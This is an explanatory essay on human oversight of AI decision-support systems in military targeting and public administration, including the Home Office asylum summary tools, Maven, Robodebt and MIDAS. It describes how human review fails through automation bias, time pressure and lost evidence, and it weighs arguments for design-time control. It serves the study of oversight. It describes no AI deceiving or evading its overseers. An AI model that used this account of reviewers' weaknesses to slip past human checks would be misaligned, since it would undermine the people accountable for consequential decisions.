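# Human oversight of AI in defence and government decisions: designing systems around human workflows

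## Where AI advises commanders and officials, and what oversight means

Human oversight of AI is the set of arrangements that let people monitor an AI system's outputs and correct, refuse or stop them while the system is in use. Armed forces and public agencies now use AI to pick out possible targets, draft intelligence, sort benefit claims and summarise asylum interviews. In many of these uses, the software is a decision support system, which gives a reviewer information, a ranking or a recommendation but does not act on it. The reviewer, who may be an officer, an intelligence analyst or a caseworker, accepts, changes or rejects what the system provides.

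Governments generally promise that this person stays responsible for the outcome. In July 2026, officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace the people who process veterans' claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). In the same report, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some of the department's employees were getting incorrect information from the claims technology. At a Washington hearing that September, critics warned that military targeting with AI may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

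How much a reviewer can do about a wrong output depends heavily on where in the workflow they see it. A workflow is the sequence of steps, people, checks and hand-overs (including informal ones) by which an organisation reaches a decision.

### From detection to strike

The targeting cycle runs from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Staffs plan many air strikes days ahead, normally 72 to 96 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Targets that turn up outside the day's plan go through a faster version, dynamic targeting, whose six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The whole sequence may have to finish within minutes.

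Suppose the target is a missile launcher parked among lorries. In the find step, a sensor detects an object that meets criteria the commander set beforehand, and analysts nominate it for a closer look. AI can do the detecting, for instance by flagging vehicle shapes in hours of drone video. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe software that compares data on a person's daily movements and habits with data on people already under suspicion, and nominates the person for a target list if the two correlate.

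In the fix step, operators turn more sensors on the object to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. This involves combining several streams of data, known as data fusion, which the US military's Maven Smart System does among other jobs. The track step keeps sensors on the target. If they lose it, the team goes back to fixing it, or even to finding it again. AI can also help with tracking. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place.

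In the fourth step, also named "target", staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to achieve it, estimate the harm to civilians, and check the strike against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the directives on when and how a force may fight). Then they obtain formal approval. AI can recommend a course of action, suggest a weapon or estimate the collateral damage. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition. The fourth step can be the longest of the six, and the Air Force doctrine suggests speeding it up by doing parts of it alongside the others.

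In the engage step, staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. In the last step, they assess the damage, which AI can also help with.

The order of the steps matters for oversight because targets are mostly identified in the fix step, before anyone asks for approval. The doctrine calls positive identification crucial to having a valid target, yet an officer who carefully checks the weapon, the civilian harm estimate and the no-strike list may still approve a strike on a lorry that software mistook for a launcher two steps earlier. There may also be fewer people between finding a target and striking it than the six steps suggest. When the aircraft that spots the target is also armed, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and the strike may go ahead without lengthy coordination. For strikes planned in advance, the senior commander approves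 the missions, and authority to engage then normally passes to the crews that fly them.

### From asylum interview to appeal

A British asylum claim follows similar steps but moves more slowly. The claimant registers the claim and gives basic details. A caseworker at the Home Office, the interior ministry, reads up on the claimant's country, and an official interviews the claimant. The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker then reviews the transcript and other evidence, consults the country policy again and writes a decision. If the Home Office refuses the claim, the claimant can appeal. In April 2025 appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average, according to EIN, a British immigration law information service.

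This workflow now includes two AI tools. The Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises country information before the interview and when the caseworker writes the decision. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the interview transcript. The search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool to all caseworkers from April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by the campaign group Open Rights Group.

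The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reported on pilots of both tools. Caseworkers with the summary tool spent 23 minutes (32 percent) less reviewing transcripts, and the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found about the same results with and without the tools. However, these checks don't show whether caseworkers would catch errors in the summaries, because technical specialists had already read every summary and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete.

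The national rollout has no such filter. Open Rights Group found that Home Office experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or about 22 percent. A failed summary does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision, since the caseworker still has the transcript, but there is disagreement over whether caseworkers read it. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that they must read all the evidence before deciding, and that the tool cannot decide a claim (Norris, 2026, in *Asylum*). Illingworth maintains that in practice the decision-maker reads the summary. The pilot cannot settle this. Users described the summary as a refresher, but the 23-minute saving, which caseworkers logged themselves, could come from navigating the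 transcript faster or from skipping parts of it.

The appeal is supposed to catch what the caseworker missed. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth notes that they never see the summary and nobody tells them that AI wrote one, which makes it hard to contest on appeal. A legal opinion from March 2026, commissioned by Open Rights Group and reported on by EIN, stresses that both tools filter the evidence because they write new text for the caseworker instead of just indexing the sources.

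Other agencies have used software at other points in the process. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help each received. A child-protection agency could similarly use software to rank incoming reports by predicted risk before a social worker opens any of them. A tool that drafted the decision letter would be even closer to the final decision, because the caseworker would start with a conclusion and the reasons for it already written. The Home Office does not describe either of its tools as doing this.

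### Three kinds of system, three kinds of approval

Public debate on military AI has concentrated on autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision support has had comparatively little attention. A person's approval means different things for autonomous weapons, for decision support, and for decisions that an agency automates completely.

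With decision support, the reviewer approves individual cases, such as a particular strike or claim. Blanchard and Bruun list three functions for such systems, which can describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. A wrong output causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, so the safeguard is the reviewer's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the output.

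An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It doesn't have to contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. A commander who launches one gives advance authorisation, which means approving the general conditions under which a system may act, such as a type of target within a certain area for a certain time. The commander has to judge the likely effects without knowing exactly what the weapon will encounter. If it misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it will attack unless something stops it.

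In a fully automated administrative decision, software applies rules or a statistical model to someone's file, and the result takes effect without an official deciding the case. People design the system, but an official may review the case only if the person complains. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, came close to this. It compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the case.

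The line between advising and deciding was unclear in Robodebt, which nominally had human reviewers, and it is no clearer in military systems. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The same hardware can therefore be decision support or an autonomous weapon, depending on the mode. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), which argues for judging particular systems instead of "AI" in general, discusses "last mile targeting", where software may take over a weapon that has lost its connection to the human operator. On the civilian side, the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person makes the final decision but mostly follows the system. It argues that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, an agency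 should design oversight as if the system were acting alone. That seems to me a sensible precaution, though it leaves open how much reliance counts as heavy.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

People who write rules for AI usually describe the human role with phrases such as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person intervenes. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg draws this distinction in the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*. If the officer overseeing a strike is distracted, the strike is delayed under the first arrangement and goes ahead under the second.

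A human in overall command decides whether, where and under what limits an organisation uses the system, and when to withdraw it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose layers of oversight that make this role more concrete. Real-time overseers correct or stop single outputs. Systemic overseers watch results across many cases, and can retrain the system or change the task around it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. A caseworker who spots one bad summary is acting as a real-time overseer, and an official who notices that summaries keep leaving out the same kind of evidence is acting as a systemic overseer.

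None of the three phrases describes how well anyone does the job. The Home Office invokes the "human in the loop" principle for its summary tool, and a person does decide every claim. But in nearly all cases, no specialist checks the summary before that person receives it.

### Meaningful human control

The debate on autonomous weapons produced a more demanding standard, meaningful human control, under which human involvement must shape the outcome. US policy uses its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The demand for meaningful human control comes partly from a worry about blame. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes an accountability gap, in which legal and moral responsibility diverge once AI takes part in judgements that people used to make alone. It lists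 meaningful human control among the remedies.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known analysis of meaningful human control in 2018. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Under tracking, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If an ambulance stops beside the missile launcher, the commander has a reason to hold fire, and a weapon that attacks regardless fails this condition. Under tracing, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

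On this account, a person can have control without approving each action. A tightly limited autonomous weapon might meet both conditions, while an officer who approves a target list without understanding how the software compiled it might not meet the second. The conditions are difficult to apply because they do not specify how much understanding is enough, or how anyone would test a system's responsiveness to reasons before using it.

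Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine does not flag, despite contrary evidence. It can cause a person to lose control of a decision while keeping the formal power to make it. Researchers have found it even among experienced radiologists reading mammograms. An officer with automation bias might accept a wrong identification although the video contradicts it, or overlook a civilian vehicle because the software did not mark it. Frequent agreement with a machine does not prove automation bias, since a reviewer should agree often with a system that is often right. The EDPS describes police in Durham, England, who frequently followed an algorithm's predictions of reoffending, as a classic case, but establishing bias would require comparing how often the officers agreed with the evidence they had in each case.

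### When an approval is a decision

A person makes a deliberate decision when they weigh the evidence and the alternatives and have a real possibility of refusing. An approval can fall well short of that. Anyone designing oversight therefore has to work out what conditions the person, the system and the organisation must meet for an approval to be a deliberate decision.

Langer and colleagues' seminar report includes one account, drawn from the philosophy of responsibility, of what an overseer needs: enough control over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues start from design and sort what makes oversight effective into human, technical and organisational factors. The two lists overlap considerably, but the second makes it easier to see who has to fix each problem.

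Oversight can fail because reviewers lack training or because the system makes its output hard to check. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores predicting severe violence by an intimate partner, and were unsure how much weight to give them. In the Home Office's pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Reviewers have only limited access to the facts if they must search 50 pages to verify one sentence, and some caseworkers said they saved little time because the references were missing.

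The organisation can undo good work on both. Polish employment advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm's categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it, and many advisers had too much work to examine individual cases closely. There may also be too few staff for anyone to review the AI's output. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

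## The argument for fitting AI to human workflows, and the arguments against

When reviewers approve outputs without really deciding, an agency can train them better, redesign their screens or hire more of them. Some critics think the trouble starts earlier, when an organisation builds the software first and only then looks for a place to put the person. They would reverse the order. No single author makes the whole case, but the work of several supplies four premises and a conclusion:

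1. Formal procedures leave out many of the informal checks that catch errors.
2. Good judgment needs time and contact with the raw evidence.
3. Software built for speed removes the informal checks, the time and the contact.
4. A person who comes in at the end of such a process inherits responsibility without understanding.
5. An organisation should therefore design the human decision first and fit the AI to it.

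The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a person with enough time and evidence will decide well enough to justify the delay. Many of the objections are to this assumption.

### What written procedures leave out

The first premise comes mainly from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), she recorded staff in a large corporation's accounting office dealing with a supplier's overdue bill. The official procedure had seven steps. Staff were to match each invoice with the purchase order and a receipt from the loading dock, check that the prices and quantities agreed, pay the supplier, and file everything together.

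In this case the purchase order was missing. The dock had marked all eight items as received, but the files showed payment for only two. The supplier said the overdue bill, for two more, was the last one. That left four items that nobody seemed to have paid for. The clerk eventually noticed that an invoice in the paid file was labelled page 2, and that the tax on it didn't match the one item it listed. The missing first page must have covered the other four. Her supervisor told her to ring the supplier, ask for that page and promise to pay the overdue bill.

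None of this detective work appears in the seven steps. Suchman concluded that a procedure describes the result staff should reach, but staff have to work out how to reach it in each case. Afterwards, the completed file looks as if they had simply followed the steps. Two AI researchers, Fikes and Henderson (1980), had already argued that carrying out an office procedure is fundamentally different from a computer executing a program. Suchman generalised the point in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which compares a plan to a map. A map can omit most of the terrain because the traveller can look at the terrain itself. Similarly, a short written procedure works for a caseworker, provided she can look at the case.

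Military targeting has its own unwritten checks. Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay prompted by the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, cites a study of the American-led air operations centre during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some shifts there and methodically reconsidered the risks before approving a strike. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. Baker thinks they caught mistakes because of this delay, which later reformers tried to eliminate.

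These cases show that informal checks exist and can matter, but not how often they work. Suchman followed a single episode and called her study preliminary. The British officers also had tighter rules of engagement, which might explain their record better than their caution does. Informal checks can also fail. Baker also recounts how, in 1999, NATO aimed at a Yugoslav government procurement office and hit the Chinese embassy, killing three journalists. An analyst had phoned headquarters that night to express doubts, but he couldn't articulate a concern when asked specifically about collateral damage, and the strike went ahead. The first premise is therefore fairly safe as a claim that procedures omit checks that sometimes matter, but much less safe if it also means that those checks are reliable.

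### Why judgment takes time

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of what automation does to judgment, discusses industrial plants and flight decks. It notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In that time they formed predictions and provisional decisions they could use later if something went wrong. An operator who has only been watching an automatic system and suddenly has to take over acts on minimal information.

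Knowledge also fades over the longer term. Bainbridge argues that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, and she worried that these plants relied on skills that the next generation of operators would never acquire.

The analogy between a chemical plant and an asylum file partly holds, because a caseworker usually can't notice that a summary leaves something out without having read the interview transcript. Unlike a plant, though, the file doesn't change while the caseworker reads it.

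But time and evidence don't guarantee a good decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in Afghanistan in 2009, when his platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters closing in. He authorised his men to engage, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were hurt. Baker's own example is Marc Garlasco, who recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders as the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting in 2003. None killed its intended target. Baker blames the speed of the process, but the underlying problem was bad intelligence. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to find out more.

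### What software built for speed removes

Baker's evidence for the third premise is the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software. Operators used to work across eight or nine separate systems and move detections between them by hand. Maven gives them a single interface, where they can turn a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks. The software then ranks the options for attacking it. In 2003, about 2,000 people worked on targeting for the whole Iraq theatre. In US Army exercises, 20 soldiers with Maven handled the same volume. By 2024 the goal was a thousand targeting decisions an hour, which would give each member of a 20-person team 72 seconds per decision. In Baker's view, having fewer people also meant fewer disagreements between them, and so fewer chances to notice mistakes.

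Some of what Maven removed was drudgery, though. Jack Shanahan, a general who oversaw the project, said analysts were spending 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks, and the original idea was to give them that time back for thinking. This can work. In research that Bainbridge reviews, pilots reported planning more with the autopilot on when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think, but less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal.

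The third premise is therefore too strong. Software can save time, but managers decide whether staff use that time to make better decisions or to make more of them. Home Office caseworkers could use the time they saved with the summary tool for either purpose.

### Responsibility without understanding

Bainbridge also calls checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". An organisation automates a decision because the computer makes it better than people do, then asks a person to make sure the computer is right. But the computer may use more data, and work faster, than anyone can follow, so the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision, it's unclear why it would be good enough to reject the computer's.

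In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) find the same mistake in legislation. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator sees that software handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, and therefore requires a person in the loop without considering how the person and the software will affect each other.

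One example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this switched off safeguards and let steering control pass between stations without the helmsmen realising. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that both helmsmen missed it. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

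A late check can still do some good. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, 93 percent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, against 44 percent of those that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the review may not explain the whole gap. It still seems to have had some value, but it looks inadequate, because nearly half the people accused after a review had done nothing fraudulent.

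Some of these sources do not fully accept the conclusion that the human decision should come first. Crootof and colleagues explicitly take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide. They want regulators to specify the person's purpose, and then regulate the person, the software and the organisation as one system. Crootof (2026) applies this to war in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writing that the US military should overhaul how it selects targets, and that putting a human in the loop "is not a solution". Bainbridge is open to leaving people out altogether when a system can fail within seconds.

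Suchman comes closest. She says designers can treat a procedure as a list of instructions, so that staff must sort out every difficulty before they enter anything into the system, or they can build a tool that helps staff investigate, which she prefers. Together, the four premises make a good case for designing the person's job and the software at the same time. They don't establish that the person's decision should have priority, and the opponents mostly deny that it should.

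### The case for control at design time

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, agrees that last-minute review is weak, and concludes that people should exercise control when they design the system. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines troops who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. Most white vans are harmless, so the troops look at how this one moves, when it appears and how close it is to known threats. Many people think only a person on the spot can make such a judgment.

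Santoro disagrees. He argues that if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a bad basis for a decision to kill. He gives a similar answer to the worry that every battle is different, arguing that a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive operational data will probably be too strange for a single exhausted operator as well.

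He also argues that any rule for the van has to trade missed threats against harm to innocent people. How much of each to accept is a matter for military doctrine, law and political leaders. If a force leaves that decision to individuals, each will decide differently, whereas a well-built system applies the same answer every time. The operators' job would change to watching for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, and stepping in when they saw them.

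Santoro's *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* extends this to civil government. Suppose software for dispatching police keeps sending too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods. Officials could override its recommendations one by one, but the cause lies in the training data and the proxies the model uses for risk. Santoro would correct those, and treat the choice between efficiency and fairness as a policy decision that needs democratic accountability.

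Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University raise a concern that Baker might share. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they point out that by the time a commander receives an AI system's request to approve a strike, the system may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets, leaving few real choices. They would build the commander's intent into the software. Their model separates what should change slowly, such as the mission's purpose and policy limits, from what has to change quickly, such as reactions to local conditions. A mathematical weighting preserves the slow part and strengthens or weakens the fast part to suit the situation. They don't explain how to translate an instruction like "avoid harming civilians" into such weights, and they offer no test results.

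Supporters of workflow-first design can accept much of this. Rules of engagement already settle some trade-offs in advance, and nobody should correct a biased model patrol by patrol. Santoro's argument about cues is also stronger than it would have been in 1983, because Suchman was criticising programs that followed fixed steps, whereas a model trained on thousands of audits might well learn to spot a missing page or an odd tax figure.

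But the clerk's next step was to ask the supplier for something that wasn't in the files. Santoro's case against overrides is about an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", and a reviewer who can consult an independent source has more. If a database lists a school as a military building, as a US database did before the Minab strike, a consistent system will repeat the error every time. Santoro also accepts that live oversight can't reliably compensate for a badly built system. MIDAS was badly built, and Michigan used it anyway. So design-time control needs a way to check, before a system goes into use, whether it is any good.

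Ramos disagrees with Santoro about close combat. He thinks AI lacks the judgment to tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. He would let AI combine sensor data and point out contradictions, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea or at high altitude. But his own story gives Santoro some support, because in it a well-trained leader with plenty of information still chose wrongly. Settling the matter would require testing people and machines on the same scenes.

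### The claim that people spoil fast systems

Some critics go further and see the human step itself as the defect. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who both teach at the US Army War College, examine the US military's reasons for combining people with AI. Each can do things the other can't, so together they have more abilities than either has alone, and the military infers that they will also perform better. Hill and Gerras think this inference fails in high-intensity war, because the person has to work at the machine's pace.

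They expect the failure to happen in stages. Sensors and drones produce decisions faster than staff can consider them, so a queue forms, and each delay leaves the next decision more out of date. Staff then improvise to clear the queue, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles without looking at each one, accepting whatever the AI suggests, or changing the settings without permission so that fewer cases reach them. The organisation still claims to have a human in the loop, but the software is making most of the decisions, including some that its designers never meant it to make. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human". EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022) quotes the law professor Woods, who likewise cites evidence that keeping people in the loop can cancel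 the benefits of automation or make things worse.

This is close to what Baker and Bainbridge describe, but the remedy is different. Hill and Gerras would reconsider the human step, while someone who accepts the workflow argument would slow the queue. The right choice depends on whether anyone can slow the queue. Hill and Gerras assume that nobody can, and they are probably correct about defence against incoming missiles. Bainbridge took a similar view of very fast failures in industrial plants. She thought these needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

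Lavender is a poor example of unavoidable speed. Another officer who used it recalled having "another 36,000 waiting", but the software had generated that queue, so commanders could presumably have shortened it. Hill and Gerras also rely on testimony and general psychology, and don't compare how a system performs with and without its reviewers. They reject the idea that people and computers do better together than either does alone, which is sometimes true. Crootof and colleagues note that it was true of chess, at least for a while.

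Stuart Nelson takes a middle position in LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025). Nelson thinks human approval works in slower, lower-risk settings and remains necessary for now, but may not keep up with systems that act independently.

### Should existing workflows survive?

The way people work now may not be worth protecting. Crootof and colleagues observe that human decision-makers are inconsistent, prejudiced and easily tired. They cite a study in which juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost.

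Military targeting went badly wrong long before Maven. Crootof discusses two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. In both, she says, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The 1999 embassy strike also involved an out-of-date database and reviews that each relied on the one before. A force that carefully fits AI to a process like that may just make the same mistakes faster.

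This is a good reason to change existing workflows, but an agency can do that and still fit AI to them. It can find out what each step achieves, keep or improve the steps that catch errors, and drop the rest. An asylum caseworker probably loses little when software finds the right country policy for her. But if she catches contradictions by reading the transcript, a new process that drops this step needs another way to catch them. It can be hard to tell which steps matter, because a tedious task may include a useful check. An analyst who copies coordinates by hand from one system to another may be wasting time, or may be the only person who would notice that the two systems disagree.

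Software can also make a workflow hard to change. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) argues that turning law and judicial decisions into code could make the law harder to change. Baker believes something similar has happened with Maven, where the rules of engagement still appear as columns on a screen but the people who used to interpret them and notice exceptions have gone. A team that tries to respect human workflows could make the same mistake by coding this year's chain of approvals into its product.

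Crootof and colleagues describe one safeguard against this in US railway regulation, which requires companies to record their assumptions about how people will perform so that they can later compare them with experience. An agency could do the same for its reviewers. If it assumed that caseworkers would open the transcript whenever a summary seemed odd, but found that they rarely did, it would know that the process needed to change.

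### An adversary that will not wait

War provides another argument for speed. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that new ways of organising would let American forces make decisions faster than China and Russia. Annett and Giordano warn that near-peer competitors are investing aggressively in military AI. Hill and Gerras argue that a delayed decision may be worse than a bad one.

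A commander could argue that if a force pauses to check, the launcher it was aiming at may escape and go on to kill people. Every pause also helps an enemy with fewer scruples, and careful procedures are little use if the side following them loses.

This argument is hard to answer where the enemy really does set the pace, and some delegation to machines may be unavoidable there. But often the enemy doesn't set the pace. Asylum offices don't face an enemy, and staffs plan many air strikes days ahead, when another hour of checking would probably do little harm.

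Speed also doesn't guarantee success. Garlasco ran the fastest targeting process the US had used up to then, and all fifty of his leadership strikes failed. Crootof reports that as the rate of civilian harm from special operations missions fell, the rate of successful missions rose. Better intelligence might explain both trends, but they provide no evidence that greater care made missions less successful.

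The hardest cases allow less time than a planned strike but more than an incoming missile. If a launcher will move in ten minutes, whether to spend three of them on a second look depends on how much harm the delay does and how many mistakes the second look catches. None of these papers measures either.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Many of the disputed points are empirical. Researchers could plant errors in an exercise and count how many the informal checks catch. They could give some reviewers an independent source of evidence and see whether they outperform the model. They could also speed up the queue to find the pace at which reviewers stop adding anything. The results would narrow the disagreement between Santoro and Ramos, and might well differ between air defence and house-to-house fighting.

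Accuracy alone wouldn't settle the argument, because it isn't the only reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop. Some are about performance, such as correcting errors or taking over in an emergency. But a person may also be there to give reasons for the decision, to respect the dignity of whoever it affects, to bear liability, or to slow the process down.

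If tests showed that Santoro's van model made half as many mistakes as soldiers do, he would have a strong case for letting it decide. Baker might still object, because he thinks a decision should mean that a person chose to do something and can be held accountable for it. After his own mistake, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Whether that accountability is worth a higher number of wrong strikes is a moral question that can't be settled by comparing error rates.

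It is still unclear who would be held responsible in practice. Santoro would spread accountability along the chain, so that an engineer who ignored known faults would be held more responsible than one who acted in good faith. In the McCain case, Crootof and colleagues quote reporting that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the navigation system had faced any known consequences. Crootof adds that US military contractors don't bear the cost of defects in their products, and that the law gives civilians no remedy for accidental harm in war. Santoro says the military would have to extend its rules on negligence and wrongdoing to the people who design, buy and test AI. Until it does, if a force removes the final approver, there may be nobody to hold responsible for a wrong strike. If it keeps an approver who can't check the system, it will probably blame that person.

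## Mapping how decisions are made before adding AI

An organisation can keep the steps that catch errors only if it knows what they are. Written procedures leave many of them out, so someone has to map the workflow by watching staff make real decisions, preferably before anyone chooses the software. The map can be a simple table with a row for each decision, though filling it in truthfully takes most of the effort.

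### What to put on the map

Interviews alone will miss much of how decisions are made. Baker's *Kill Chain* describes a "bureaucratic double bind". Organisations that run on formal rules need staff to interpret those rules and notice exceptions, but admitting this would undermine the authority they get from appearing to follow rules. So staff use their judgment and present it as following procedure. A mapping team that only asks people how they work will probably hear the official procedure. It will learn more by watching them handle an awkward case, like the unpaid invoice in Suchman's study.

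The team lists every decision, including those that nobody thinks of as decisions. Adding a building to a target list is a decision, and so, in effect, is leaving it there for ten years, although perhaps no one ever considered removing it.

The map should record the evidence the person actually looks at for each decision, which may be less than what is available to them (e.g. an asylum summary instead of the full transcript). The team should also ask whether any evidence about results comes from outside the system. In the late 1960s the US Air Force scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a jungle supply route, to find North Vietnamese trucks for its aircraft to bomb. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. According to Baker, the CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to be in all of North Vietnam.

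The map should show who can object to each decision, how they would do it, and whether an objection stops the decision from taking effect. A right to email an objection to a shared inbox is of little use if the strike or refusal goes ahead in the meantime.

The origin, owner and age of data should be known. American target data have an origin and an owner, at least on paper. In the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, each location has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Age should be counted from when someone last compared the entry with the real place, but this is harder to establish because a file may carry a much newer date from a spelling correction.

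The team examines delays last because they are the easiest to misjudge. For each wait, it asks what people do during that time. A file may just sit in a queue, or a colleague on the next shift may see it afresh, or new information may arrive. Records of cases that staff withdrew, corrected or sent back at that point help show which kind of wait it was. The map also has to show where work moves backward. The US Air Force's 1998 targeting guide, which Baker quotes, described the functions of targeting as "intertwined", with the specialist going back to refine the objectives as well as forward to assess feasibility.

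Observation has limits because people may work more carefully when watched, and a month of visits may not reveal a rare error. Tracing past mistakes back through the workflow helps find rare errors. The evidence for mapping comes mostly from accidents that a map might have prevented, and hardly any comes from trials comparing projects with and without a map.

### What integrators have to find out

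An integrator is the company or in-house team that connects AI models to an organisation's data, screens and approvals. It works between the developer, who may never see the customer's data, and the users, who see information on a screen but not how it got there. Palantir, a data company, is the prime software integrator for the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* An integrator is often the only party that can see when a warning in one system fails to reach the next.

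Before building anything, the integrator has to find out which database counts as authoritative and who may correct it. It needs to know whether the new screen will show a record's age and any warning attached to the record. It should also ask which tools the project will leave unconnected and what staff have been writing in them. If the software will copy information that people used to copy by hand, the integrator should find out what those people noticed while copying.

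When several AI systems are combined, information that people need to judge a result can be lost between them. In March 2026 Palantir described feeding detections from another company's AI into Maven, where users could ask a language model about them. A detection might come with a confidence score and the name of the sensor that produced it. If these are lost before the answer reaches an officer, the officer can't tell a clear sighting from a guess.

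Changing a model is also a reason to review the map. The Pentagon is replacing Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven has used, after a dispute over limits on its use. Although Palantir describes its software as able to work with any model, staff who have learned where one model's summaries are weak will have to learn where its replacement's are.

Palantir had a good opportunity to observe how soldiers made decisions, because it placed engineers alongside them in Scarlet Dragon, the series of US Army exercises that tested Maven. But according to Baker, each exercise was meant to show how fast the system could get from detection to decision. The engineers would therefore have had little reason to record what errors the slow steps caught. An agency that wants this information should probably require it in the integrator's contract.

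### Maven before and after

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The project produced a software platform called the Maven Smart System.

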